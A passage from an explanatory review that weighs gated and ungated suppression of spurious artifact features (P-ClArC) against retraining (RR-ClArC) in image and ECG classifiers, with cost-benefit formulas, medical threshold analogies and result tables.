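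These losses are generally smaller than those in Bareeva and colleagues, so the ungated version is a more realistic alternative here. Whether it is worth using depends on how common the artifact is. For VGG16 on HyperKvasir, P-ClArC raised accuracy by 21 points on images with the timestamp and lowered it by 19 points on clean ones, so overall accuracy would improve only if more than about 48 percent of images had a timestamp. The gated version raised accuracy by 22 points on images with the timestamp with no measurable loss on clean ones, so it would help even if timestamps were rare.

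In two other types of network, suppression caused no measurable loss of clean accuracy, so a gate would have had no loss to reduce. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, clean accuracy was 0.81, 0.93 and 0.80 on the three datasets with or without suppression, but suppression also helped little on images with the artifact.

The other network classifies electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Pahde and colleagues used 21,837 recordings and added noise to half of those from patients with left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Suppression worked well on recordings with the noise. The original network, P-ClArC and the gated version all had a clean accuracy of 0.96.

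The accuracy measure in the ECG result is too coarse to show whether suppression can be free of side effects. It appears to be an average over 23 heart conditions. When the noise was present in every test recording, the original network wrongly reported hypertrophy in 43 percent of the recordings without hypertrophy, yet accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, which is about the drop expected if a 43-point loss on one condition were averaged over 23. A 10-point loss on clean recordings for hypertrophy alone would lower the average by less than half a point, which could disappear in rounding.

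### Independent evidence

Both studies come from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin and share three authors: Frederik Pahde, Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin. Bareeva and colleagues presented theirs at a 2024 workshop of CVPR, a computer vision conference. As of December 2026, no other group seems to have published a test of R-ClArC's accuracy on clean data.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) was the most obvious opportunity for an independent test of R-ClArC. It compares five ways of correcting networks, including P-ClArC, but Delzer and Bender write that R-ClArC "appeared too recently to be included". Even their study would not have been entirely independent, because they work at the Technical University of Berlin, with which Samek is affiliated.

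Delzer and Bender's P-ClArC results provide little evidence about accuracy loss on clean images, because the accuracy they report is an average over four groups of test images, divided by class and by presence of the misleading feature. With correct group labels, P-ClArC raised this average in all nine of their settings, by 0.9 to 27.5 points, but a gain on images with the feature could hide a loss on clean ones. Delzer and Bender also fine-tuned the layers after the projection for up to 100 epochs, which could let the network adapt to the missing direction. The two Fraunhofer studies used P-ClArC without fine-tuning.

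Delzer and Bender consider the choice of layer crucial for preserving accuracy on clean images, and they searched for the best one. Bareeva and colleagues used the last convolutional layer in every network, so a better layer might have prevented some of the accuracy loss on clean images that their gates avoided. Some of the misleading features in Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study are also never absent. For example, every tissue image in one dataset has the colour cast of one of two hospitals. A gate therefore has no clean images to leave unchanged, and suppression has to apply to all images or to an arbitrary half of them.

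*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) provides independent evidence of the problem that gates are meant to solve. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues used P-ClArC as a baseline for their own method of editing networks. They attached a pattern to some training images of one class, trained a network on the data, and measured accuracy on clean images of that class and on the whole test set.

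| Dataset | Clean images of the class, before | After P-ClArC | Whole test set, before | After P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 16.9 | 94.0 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet | 81.3 | 8.3 | 69.0 | 66.8 |

P-ClArC may have done unusually badly here, since it had only 20 cleaned images and Yang and colleagues had no reason to tune a competing method carefully. But losses of more than 70 points are similar to the worst results from Berlin.

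Yang and colleagues did not test a gate, but their figures suggest which type could have helped. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a loss of 77.5 points in one class would by itself lower overall accuracy by 7.8 points. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.7 points, so the other nine classes gained slightly on average. Nearly all the harm fell on clean images of the class with the pattern. A class gate would still correct those images, so only an artifact gate or a combined gate could have spared them.

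ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the affected class accounts for less than 0.1 points of the 2.2-point drop in overall accuracy. The rest of the loss came from other classes, and a class gate would not have applied suppression to most of their images.

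## The case that gating moves the cost onto detector errors

Clean test sets can measure how much accuracy a gate preserves, but not the harm from artifacts the detector misses. When the detector misses an artifact, the gate leaves the network's original prediction in place, including any effect of the shortcut. P-ClArC without a gate avoids this problem because it corrects every image. According to the objection, gating therefore only moves the harm of suppression from clean images in general to the images that the detector gets wrong.

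### Why the objection is serious

Suppression is meant to fix predictions on images with the artifact, so it fails at its main task whenever the detector misses one. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions for applying the correction "may not always be accurate" and that the correction may then not be applied to an image that needs it. They give this as the reason P-ClArC did better than all three gates in VGG16 when every ISIC test image had a reflection.

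Misses are also hard to notice. If 5 percent of images contain a band-aid and the detector misses a fifth of those, the misses make up 1 percent of all images. Overall accuracy would fall by at most one point even if the network got them all wrong, and some of them could show melanomas. A 15-point loss of accuracy on clean images is obvious as soon as someone measures it.

Suppression may do more harm on falsely flagged images than on average clean images, because the detector and the suppression use the same layer. A clean image that resembles the artifact in that layer is more likely to trigger the detector, and it probably also lies far along the artifact direction. Suppression then moves it further and is more likely to flip its prediction.

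An accurate detector doesn't guarantee that correcting the flagged cases helps. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) tested this with language-model agents. A second model, the critic, estimated whether an agent would fail its task. If failure seemed likely, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The critic had an AUC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training, but on a set of difficult questions the interventions lowered one agent's success rate from 64 to 38 percent and left another's unchanged at 70 percent. Interrupting an agent is very different from editing an activation, but in both cases the result depends on how much a justified correction gains and how much an unjustified one loses, and the detector's accuracy doesn't measure either.

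### The balance of gains and losses

Whether a gate reduces the total cost is a matter of arithmetic. Bareeva and colleagues don't calculate this balance, so the formulas below are an original derivation rather than a published result. They use six quantities, shown here with the values of an invented example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| π | prevalence | 5% |
| s | sensitivity | 80% |
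| f | false-positive rate | 5% |
| g | gain in accuracy when suppression acts on images with the artifact | 35 points |
| c | clean loss without a gate | 15 points |
| c_F | clean loss among the clean images that the detector flags | 30 points |

(In the formula for graded gates, g stood for the strength of the correction. Here it is a gain in accuracy.)

Compared with the uncorrected network, suppression without a gate changes overall accuracy by

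πg − (1 − π)c

With a gate, the change is

πsg − (1 − π)f·c_F

if the images that the detector misses would have gained as much as those it flags. The gate is better than ungated suppression when the second expression is larger than the first, which means

(1 − π)(c − f·c_F) > π(1 − s)g

The left side is the clean loss that the gate avoids, and the right side is the gain that it gives up through misses. False alarms only reduce the clean loss that the gate avoids, because ungated suppression harms the same images. Only misses add a loss that ungated suppression doesn't cause. The objection is therefore wrong about false alarms if the alternative is to suppress the artifact in every image.

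If the alternative is instead to leave the network unchanged, only false alarms do harm. When the detector misses an artifact, the image gets the same prediction it would have had without gating.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that people often measure different costs from different baselines without noticing. He recommends measuring benefits relative to the state before the decision, which here is the uncorrected network. Someone who adds g for each artifact the gate catches and also subtracts g for each one it misses counts the same gain twice.

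### An invented example

The values in the table are roughly realistic for ungated suppression. In VGG16, P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean ISIC images by 15.7 points. When every image had a reflection, it raised accuracy by 36.7 points, from 20.1 to 56.8 percent. The invented sensitivity is high, though, since the artifact gate kept only about a fifth of that gain.

Of 10,000 images, 500 contain the artifact and 9,500 are clean. Without a gate, suppression gains 175 correct predictions on the images with the artifact and loses 1,425 on the clean ones. With the gate, the detector flags 400 images with the artifact and 475 clean ones. Suppression then gains 140 correct predictions on the flagged images with the artifact and loses 142.5 on the flagged clean ones.

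The gate cuts the clean loss by 90 percent, from 15 points to 1.5, which is a success by the previous section's measure. But the gated network still has a net loss of 2.5 predictions, so it is no more accurate than the uncorrected one. It is far better than the ungated version, which loses 1,250.

Prevalence changes the picture completely:

| Prevalence | Net change without a gate | Net change with the gate |
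|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1,450 | −120.5 |
| 5% | −1,250 | −2.5 |
| 30% | 0 | +735 |
| 50% | +1,000 | +1,325 |
| 80% | +2,500 | +2,210 |

The gate and ungated suppression break even when

π / (1 − π) = (c − f·c_F) / ((1 − s)g) = 13.5 / 7

which gives a prevalence of about 66 percent. Above this, misses cost more than the gate saves on clean images. The gate and the uncorrected network break even at about 5.1 percent. With this detector, the best policy is therefore to leave the network alone below 5.1 percent, use the gate between 5.1 and 66 percent, and suppress the artifact in every image above 66 percent.

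A doctor can likewise treat a patient, withhold treatment, or test first. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is useful only when the probability falls between the two.

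Even a poor test can be useful in that range. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use a hypothetical test for aggressive prostate cancer, which 10 percent of the men in their example have. The test finds only 40 percent of these cancers and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other men. They score a policy by its net benefit:

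sensitivity × prevalence − false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × w

Here w is the harm of an unnecessary biopsy as a fraction of the benefit of finding a cancer. Dividing the formula for the gate by g gives the same expression, with w = c_F/g.

If finding a cancer is worth nine unnecessary biopsies, the test has a net benefit of 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of zero. If finding a cancer is worth 19 unnecessary biopsies, the net benefit is 0.035 for the test and 0.053 for biopsying everyone. A test that misses most cancers can therefore be better or worse than biopsying everyone, depending on how much unnecessary biopsies matter.

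### The best threshold

A detector usually outputs a score, and someone has to choose the score above which it flags an image. Suppose the score can be converted into a probability p that the artifact is present. Suppressing it then changes the expected accuracy on that image by

pg − (1 − p)c

This is positive when

p > c / (c + g)

With c = 15 and g = 35, the threshold is 30 percent. The gate should therefore suppress the artifact in some images that are probably clean, because a justified correction gains more than an unjustified one loses.

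The medical equivalent is the treatment threshold for a doctor with no further test available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version, also by Pauker and Kassirer, as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Setting B = g and H = c gives c/(c + g).

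If the accuracy loss on clean images varies with the detector's score, the threshold should use the loss for images with similar scores. In the invented example, the clean images that the detector flags lose 30 points on average, so suppressing the artifact in flagged images raises average accuracy only if more than 30/(30 + 35), or 46.2 percent, of them contain it. At a prevalence of 5 percent, 400 of the 875 flagged images (45.7 percent) contain it, so the gate slightly lowers average accuracy.

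The gain from suppression may also vary with the detector's score. A faint or partly hidden artifact is probably harder to detect, but it may influence the prediction less. If the missed images would have gained only 10 points and the average gain is still 35, the flagged images must gain 41.25. At a prevalence of 5 percent, the gate would then gain 22.5 predictions overall instead of losing 2.5, and ungated suppression would be better only above a prevalence of about 87 percent.

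Prevalence affects the probability p but not the threshold c/(c + g). Bareeva and colleagues weighted images with and without the artifact equally in training, so an image on the boundary of their detectors is about equally typical of both groups. Its probability of containing the artifact therefore roughly equals the artifact's prevalence. If only 5 percent of images contain the artifact, that probability is far below the threshold of 30 percent, and the detector flags too many images.

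Elkan proves a formula for adjusting probabilities to a new prevalence. For a detector trained on balanced groups, the formula multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by π/(1 − π), where p is the detector's probability and π is the new prevalence. At a prevalence of 5 percent, a balanced detector should flag an image only if it assigns the artifact a probability of at least 89 percent, which corresponds to a true probability of 30 percent. An SVM's score isn't a probability, so it would be easier to try different cut-offs on held-out images. Elkan recommends this for classifiers that rank examples well but give inaccurate probabilities.

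A better cut-off can change whether a gate is worth using. At a prevalence of 5 percent, if a stricter cut-off lowered sensitivity to 60 percent and the false-positive rate to 1 percent, with c_F unchanged, the gate would gain 105 correct predictions and lose 28.5. At 80 percent prevalence, a more lenient cut-off might raise sensitivity to 95 percent and the false-positive rate to 30 percent. If accuracy on the flagged clean images then fell by 20 points on average, the net gain would be 2,540 correct predictions, slightly more than the 2,500 from suppressing the artifact in every image.

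A gate that flags nothing is equivalent to the uncorrected network, and one that flags everything is equivalent to ungated suppression, so in principle a gate with the best cut-off can never do worse than either. The objection is strongest against a gate whose cut-off hasn't been adjusted for how common the artifact is, and how much harm each kind of detector error does, where the gate will be used.

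### When some errors are worse than others

Accuracy counts every error equally, but missing a melanoma is much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* gives 2 to 20 percent as the relevant range of biopsy thresholds for ruling out melanoma. A threshold of 5 percent means missing one melanoma is as bad as doing 19 unnecessary biopsies.

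In the threshold formula, such weights multiply g and c. If each prediction gained is worth w_g and each one lost costs w_c, the gate should suppress the artifact when

p > w_c·c / (w_c·c + w_g·g)

The direction of the shift depends on which errors suppression fixes and which it causes. The table uses a weight of 19 and the invented values from above:

| Suppression fixes | Suppression causes on clean images | Best threshold | Gate beats no correction above | Ungated suppression beats the gate above |
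|---|---|---|---|---|
| errors as serious as those it causes | errors as serious as those it fixes | 30% | 5.1% | 66% |
| missed melanomas | unnecessary biopsies | 2.2% | 0.3% | 9.2% |
| unnecessary biopsies | missed melanomas | 89% | 50% | 97% |

The last two columns show prevalences and assume that the detector's cut-off stays the same.

Band-aids make a network more likely to call a melanoma benign, but suppression can do the same in clean images, so band-aids may not belong in the second row. As described above, P-ClArC probably made EfficientNet-B0 classify every clean ISIC image as a common mole. In the second row, missing a band-aid would be so harmful that ungated suppression beats the gate once 9.2 percent of images contain one. But if serious errors are equally common among the gains and the losses, the weights cancel and the threshold returns to 30 percent.

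The third row could apply to the microscope-like circle that Pahde and colleagues added to melanoma images. A network that treats the circle as a sign of melanoma will raise false alarms on benign images that contain it, so suppression mostly prevents unnecessary biopsies. If suppression also makes the network miss melanomas in clean images, the gate should apply it only when the circle is almost certainly present.

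The weights also depend on who sets them. Djulbegovic and colleagues adjust the medical threshold to reflect how a patient values the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (2023), Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues asked 12 dermatologists how high the probability of malignancy had to be before they would remove a lesion, and ten gave complete answers. Applying those ten dermatologists' thresholds to an existing classifier, instead of a 50 percent cutoff, raised the share of melanomas removed from 68.4 to 85.4 percent without retraining.

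However, a lower threshold also means removing more benign lesions. Barata and colleagues simulated the monitoring of 524 patients who had 55 early melanomas between them. Moving from the experts' median threshold to their lowest one raised the number of melanomas removed from 14 to 27, and the number of patients who would lose more than three benign lesions from 13 to 98. Changing the threshold of a fixed classifier only trades one kind of error for another, whereas adding a gate to ungated suppression brings in new information from the detector about which images need the correction.

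### Two meanings of "moving the cost"

To compare total costs, it helps to measure each policy against a perfect gate, which would flag every image with the artifact and no clean ones. In the invented example with equal weights, the policies fall short of it by the following numbers of correct predictions per 10,000 images:

| Prevalence | Without a gate | With the gate: misses | With the gate: false alarms | With the gate: total |
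|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,425 | 35 | 142.5 | 177.5 |
| 50% | 750 | 350 | 75 | 425 |
| 66% | 512 | 461 | 51 | 512 |
| 80% | 300 | 560 | 30 | 590 |

Gating moves the accuracy loss to different images without changing the total only at the break-even prevalence of 66 percent. Above that prevalence, it increases the total.

Gating can also reduce the total accuracy loss while shifting part of what remains onto other images. At a prevalence of 50 percent, the gate reduces the loss by 43 percent, but 82 percent of the remaining loss falls on images with the artifact, which lose no accuracy under ungated suppression. Whether that is acceptable is partly a question of fairness. For example, if patients with band-aids are mostly people who have just had a biopsy, the gate makes diagnosis less reliable for them and more reliable for everyone else.

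Clean accuracy alone can't distinguish the two meanings. To compare the totals, researchers need the accuracy of the uncorrected, ungated and gated networks on both a clean and a biased test set, and the artifact's prevalence in actual use, π. If the gate raises accuracy by G points on the biased set and lowers it by C points on the clean one, its net effect is πG − (1 − π)C. This calculation doesn't require the detector's sensitivity or false-positive rate, because G and C already include their effects. It assumes that artifacts inserted into test images are as easy to detect as natural ones and affect the network as much.

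For VGG16 on the endoscopy images, Pahde and colleagues' results fit neither meaning. The gate helped as much as P-ClArC on images with the timestamp and avoided the accuracy loss on clean images, so it would be the better choice however common the timestamp is.

To find out which images still lose accuracy, researchers would have to record whether each test image contains the artifact, whether the detector flags it, and what the network predicts with and without suppression. This takes little extra compute, since only the head has to run twice. They could then calculate c_F from the clean images that the detector flags, and the accuracy lost to misses from the images with the artifact that it fails to flag. Breaking the results down by diagnosis would show how many of the errors are missed melanomas. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends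 reporting a measure such as net benefit for medical models, because purely statistical measures ignore the consequences of different errors.

Vasudev and colleagues show that a small paired trial can be informative. They ran 50 simulated household tasks with and without the critic. Without it, the agent failed at 89 percent of them. Interventions rescued about 12 percent of the failures and spoiled about 56 percent of the successes. By the same algebra as above, interventions help only if the agent fails more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82 percent, of the time. The agent's failure rate was slightly higher than that, which implied a small benefit, and in the full test of 202 tasks the success rate rose by up to 2.8 points. A trial of this size would probably contain too few artifacts to evaluate a gate reliably. At 5 percent prevalence, 50 randomly chosen images would include only two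 or three with the artifact, so researchers would have to collect such images separately and weight the results by prevalence.

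## The case for repairing the suppression or retraining instead

The formulas in the previous section take the gain from suppression as given, which critics of gating can question. Even a perfect detector only decides which images get the correction, so if the correction is faulty, the images that need help get a faulty correction. Critics can therefore argue for finding a better artifact direction or retraining the network instead.

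### Harm to the images that the gate corrects

Bareeva and colleagues concede much of this. They write that suppression may still alter valid features in images with the artifact, and that suppressing a single direction may not be enough to stop a network from using the artifact. Their results include examples of both.

One example comes from EfficientNet-B0 in the ten-class bird data, where the artifact gate preserved most of the clean accuracy. The figures fit a test set with 66 class-0 birds that have background objects and 34 that don't. The uncorrected network must have recognised at least 30 of those 34, because the class gate lost 30 correct predictions on clean images and can only spoil correct predictions of class 0. Since the network could usually identify the class without the objects, it should still have recognised most of the other 66 birds if suppression had made them look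 like birds without objects. Instead, its correct predictions for those 66 fell from 64 to 1 with the artifact gate, and to 0 without a gate.

The result was similar for natural artifacts. The ISIC test set seems to contain 56 images with a band-aid, skin marker or reflection. EfficientNet-B0 classified 47 of them correctly before correction and 34 with the artifact gate. Some of that drop is legitimate, because the shortcut had raised the original accuracy. But the gated network's F1 score on these images was 18.9 percent, which is what it would get by giving all 56 the same label, if they come from four classes. So although the gated network was 83.5 percent accurate on clean images, it was almost certainly useless on images with an artifact.

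The harm isn't universal. In ResNet18 and VGG16, the artifact gate slightly improved accuracy on the same images, by one and two correct predictions.

### Suppression that fails outright

In the green-box backdoor experiment, the uncorrected VGG16 correctly classified 9 of the 33 birds with the box (27.3 percent). Ungated suppression reduced this to 0. With the artifact gate, the network got only 1 right, because the detector found the boxes and triggered the suppression. With the class gate or the combined gate, neither of which reduced this network's accuracy on clean data, it got 9 right, the same as without correction.

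Overlap between the box and the features of class 1 can't easily explain this failure. Removing those features should push birds towards class 0, as it did in ResNet18. But in VGG16, suppression pushed every bird towards class 1.

A common measure of success also did not reveal the problem. Bareeva and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to measure how much of each prediction came from the box's region. In VGG16, this share fell from 22.7 percent to 11.8 percent with ungated suppression and to 9.9 percent with the artifact gate, even though almost every prediction was wrong.

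Suppression also failed in EfficientNet-B0, where the number of correct predictions for birds with a box fell from 2 to 1. In ResNet18 the number rose from 4 to 33, but that was because the network collapsed to class 0, as described earlier. There is no clear evidence that suppression restored any of the three networks' ability to tell the classes apart when the box is present.

In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) tested ungated P-ClArC in twelve combinations of network and dataset. They inserted artifacts into skin images, hand X-rays and ImageNet photographs. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, they used visible collars, which occur naturally in the photos and less often on blond people. P-ClArC changed clean accuracy by at most 1.1 points in eight of the twelve cases, so a gate could prevent almost no accuracy loss there. The table shows accuracy in percent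 for the other four.

| Network | Dataset | Clean, before | Clean, P-ClArC | Biased, before | Biased, P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CelebA | 93.7 | 56.6 | 82.8 | 60.8 |
| ResNet18 | ISIC | 81.8 | 60.8 | 56.8 | 59.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Hand X-rays | 78.2 | 65.2 | 44.3 | 35.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ISIC | 84.2 | 19.7 | 62.9 | 29.6 |

In three of these cases, suppression also lowered accuracy on images with the artifact, and in the fourth, accuracy on those images rose by only 3.1 points. A gate could have protected the clean images, but in the three cases where accuracy fell on both kinds of image, leaving the network unchanged would have been better still. However, suppression can work even when it causes a large loss on clean data. In the VGG16 that Pahde and colleagues trained on ISIC images, P-ClArC halved clean accuracy but more than doubled accuracy on the biased test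 set, from 0.25 to 0.58.

Suppression failed differently in their vision transformers, where it had almost no effect. It raised accuracy on the biased test sets from 0.27 to 0.30 for skin images, from 0.42 to 0.43 for endoscopy images and from 0.25 to 0.32 for chest X-rays. The gated version scored within 0.01 of the ungated one. In the transformer's last layer, a linear classifier separated images with these artifacts from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.97, so a gate could have detected the artifacts easily but had no effective correction to apply.

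### A better direction

If P-ClArC harms images because the estimated direction includes neighbouring concepts, a better estimate should help every image, flagged or not. Erogullari and colleagues estimate the directions of all known concepts together and penalise overlap between them. They minimise

L = L_CAV + α ‖W ∘ (CCᵀ − I)‖²

L_CAV is the error that a pattern CAV minimises when it is estimated alone. The rows of *C* are the concept directions, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. Subtracting the identity matrix *I* removes each direction's similarity with itself. *W* multiplies the entries one by one to give chosen pairs extra weight. The penalty is therefore a weighted sum of squared cosines, which is zero when all directions are at right angles to each other.

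The timestamp experiment described earlier used this method, and P-ClArC did well on both clean and biased images only when it used the adjusted direction. Erogullari and colleagues adjusted 42 directions at once: 40 facial attributes, the timestamp and the white box. They gave the chosen pairs a weight of 100, and because the weight is squared, the penalty on those pairs is 10,000 times as large.

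If α is too large, the directions end up at right angles but no longer represent their concepts. For one network on CelebA, α values between 0.0001 and 1 gave nearly perfect right angles without making the concepts harder to separate on average. Individual concepts still changed, with "pale skin" becoming easier to separate and "young" becoming harder.

The adjustment costs nothing only if the overlap comes from the estimate. If the network itself represents the artifact and a valid feature along overlapping directions, there is a trade-off. Suppose the artifact moves an activation by (1, 0) and the valid feature moves it by (0.6, 0.8):

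- Suppressing (1, 0) removes the artifact completely but reduces the valid feature to (0, 0.8).
- Suppressing (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the valid feature, leaves that feature intact. But it also leaves (0.36, 0.48) of the artifact, which is exactly 0.6 times the valid feature.

In the second case, the head would read the artifact as a weak version of the valid feature.

For three inserted artifacts in VGG16, Dreyer and colleagues estimated directions that had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change that the artifact caused, and P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.1 points. They report similar alignment for the other two networks, but P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy much more in those. A well-aligned direction may therefore not be enough to preserve clean accuracy.

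The method also needs labels for the neighbouring concepts. CelebA comes with 40 labelled attributes, but someone correcting a skin classifier would first have to work out that pale skin overlaps with reflections, and then label the images for pale skin.

### Retraining with a penalty

Dreyer and colleagues propose changing the network instead. Their method, Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC), fine-tunes the head with an extra term in the training loss:

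L = classification loss + λ (∇f(a) · v)²

The gradient ∇f(a) measures how the head's output changes when the activation moves slightly. Its product with *v* is the change along the artifact direction, so the penalty trains the head to be less sensitive to that direction. The layers before the head stay fixed because the artifact direction could otherwise move during training.

For a head that computes a weighted sum wᵀa, the gradient is *w* and RR-ClArC's penalty is (wᵀv)². This penalty pushes the head's dependence on *v* towards zero, whereas P-ClArC sets the input's position along *v* to a constant.

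P-ClArC is equivalent to replacing the head's weights *w* with w − (wᵀv)v and adjusting the constant term. This gives only one of many heads that give no weight to *v*, and nothing ensures that it classifies accurately. Fine-tuning can search among these heads for one that fits the training labels.

In the two-neuron example at the start, w = (1, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Suppression leaves the head with weights of (0.16, −0.12), and the head then misclassifies the clean class-1 image. A head with weights of (−0.8, 0.6) is also unaffected by *v*, but it classifies all three inputs correctly with a threshold of −2.6. It gives the class-0 image a score of −4.6 with or without the artifact, and the class-1 image a score of −0.6.

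Pahde and colleagues likewise argue that editing a real network after training removes a bad strategy but doesn't let the network learn a new one. They compared RR-ClArC with gated P-ClArC on the medical datasets described earlier, whose biased test sets have the artifact in every image.

| Network | Dataset | Biased, uncorrected | Biased, gated P-ClArC | Biased, RR-ClArC | Clean, gated P-ClArC | Clean, RR-ClArC |
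|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ISIC2019 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| ResNet50 | HyperKvasir | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ResNet50 | CheXpert | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| VGG16 | ISIC2019 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| VGG16 | HyperKvasir | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| VGG16 | CheXpert | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

RR-ClArC was 3 to 16 points more accurate than the gate on biased images in every row, and its clean accuracy was within 2 points of the gate's. Ungated P-ClArC, which suppresses the artifact in every input, still reached only 0.59 accuracy on biased images for ResNet50 on ISIC2019, so the gate's shortfall comes from the suppression itself rather than from detector misses.

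The gate can still be the better choice when the artifact is rare. For VGG16 on ISIC2019, RR-ClArC was 5 points more accurate than the gate on biased images and 2 points less accurate on clean ones, so it would be more accurate overall only if more than about 29 percent of images had the artifact.

RR-ClArC raised accuracy on biased images in all twelve of Dreyer and colleagues' cases. In the four where P-ClArC did badly on clean images, RR-ClArC reached 92.6, 71.2, 70.3 and 75.6 percent on biased ones, in the order of the earlier table. But it also lowered accuracy on clean images, by up to 5.5 points across the twelve cases. Dreyer and colleagues expected some loss, because the penalty also discourages the model from using valid features that overlap with the artifact.

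RR-ClArC can also limit its correction to one class, as a class gate does. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to ImageNet photographs of tench, a kind of fish. P-ClArC lowered accuracy for classes such as "digital clock", which need features related to timestamps. Applying RR-ClArC's penalty only to the tench score preserved accuracy for those classes.

Retraining was not always better than suppression. In the ECG network, suppression with P-ClArC reduced the false-positive rate for hypertrophy on noisy recordings from 43 to 2 percent, with or without a gate, while retraining with RR-ClArC reduced it only to 9 percent.

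In the vision transformers, RR-ClArC did no better than suppression. It reduced the measured sensitivity along the artifact direction to 0.00 on all three datasets, but accuracy on biased images was only 0.31, 0.42 and 0.31. The artifact probably also influenced the output through other directions, in which case neither a gate nor a penalty on this one direction could fix the network.

A method that penalises sensitivity to the artifact's pixels did better in the transformers. Accuracy on biased images rose to 0.59 for skin images and 0.54 for endoscopy images, while accuracy on clean images fell by 4 and 1 points respectively. The method needs a mask showing where the artifact is in each image, so Pahde and colleagues didn't use it for the brightened X-rays.

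### Evidence from 2026

In their reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested five methods in difficult conditions. Except in one medical dataset, the training sets had only 800 images, with 8 in each of the smallest groups. The table shows the average group accuracy of the methods when they had correct group labels, averaged over the nine settings. The uncorrected networks averaged 64.7%.

| Method | What it does | Mean accuracy | Settings improved |
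|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting | retrains the last layer on equal-sized groups | 68.8 | 8 |
| Group DRO | retrains the whole network, giving more weight to groups with high loss | 71.3 | 9 |
| P-ClArC with fine-tuning | suppresses the direction, then retrains the later layers | 75.2 | 9 |
| RR-ClArC | retrains with a penalty on the direction | 78.9 | 8 |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | adds generated images, then retrains the last layer | 84.1 | 8 |

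RR-ClArC beat P-ClArC in eight of the nine settings, by up to 14.9 points. The exception was one version of the tissue images from two hospitals, where P-ClArC improved the average by 6.1 points and RR-ClArC slightly reduced it.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation did best overall. It generates altered versions of each image that change the network's prediction. A teacher, who would normally be a human expert, picks out the ones whose true class hasn't changed, and the method adds these to the training data with their correct labels. It needs no group labels, but it required more resources than any other method in the comparison.

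These results support repairing networks by some kinds of retraining, but not all. The two methods that use neither an artifact direction nor generated images did worse than P-ClArC with fine-tuning. However, Deep Feature Reweighting was at a disadvantage in eight settings because it had only 32 images to retrain on, all of which the network had already seen.

Small datasets also make retraining harder to tune. In most settings, the smallest validation groups contained two images each, and Delzer and Bender conclude that so few images make tuning unreliable. This probably affects RR-ClArC more than P-ClArC, because RR-ClArC also needs a penalty strength, for which Pahde and colleagues tried 24 values.

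An edit without retraining can preserve most of a network's overall accuracy and still leave the network unrepaired. The edit by Vitry and colleagues, described earlier, barely lowered overall accuracy, but the network still got almost half of the examples in the worst-performing group wrong.

### The reply from the gate's defenders

A gate doesn't require retraining the network, and its operator can switch it off at any time because it keeps the original weights. Fine-tuning VGG16 with RR-ClArC takes only about 20 percent longer than ordinary fine-tuning, but RR-ClArC still requires training data and a new round of tuning for each network.

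Unlike retraining, gating also guarantees that unflagged images keep their original predictions. Fine-tuning can change any prediction, and a retrained network with the same clean accuracy may make its mistakes on different patients. Earlier tests of the original network therefore remain valid for unflagged images with gating, but a retrained network needs new tests.

A gate may reduce the harm from a faulty correction. When every ISIC test image had a reflection, ungated P-ClArC lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 57.9 to 51.7 percent, while the three gates raised it to between 59.8 and 65.7 percent. Gates remove fewer directions from each image and leave some images uncorrected, but the figures don't show which of these helped.

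Defenders can also argue that gating and repair are compatible. A gate could apply suppression along a direction adjusted to be at right angles to other concepts, but none of the studies discussed here tests this. Erogullari and colleagues used their adjusted direction without a gate, and neither Bareeva and colleagues nor Pahde and colleagues made this adjustment to the directions they used with their gates.

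A gate could also choose between the original head and the retrained one. RR-ClArC leaves the earlier layers fixed, so both heads can use the same activations, and only flagged images would need the retrained head. This could help in cases like EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC images, where RR-ClArC gained 12.7 points on biased images but lost 5.5 on clean ones. None of the RR-ClArC results above include a gate.

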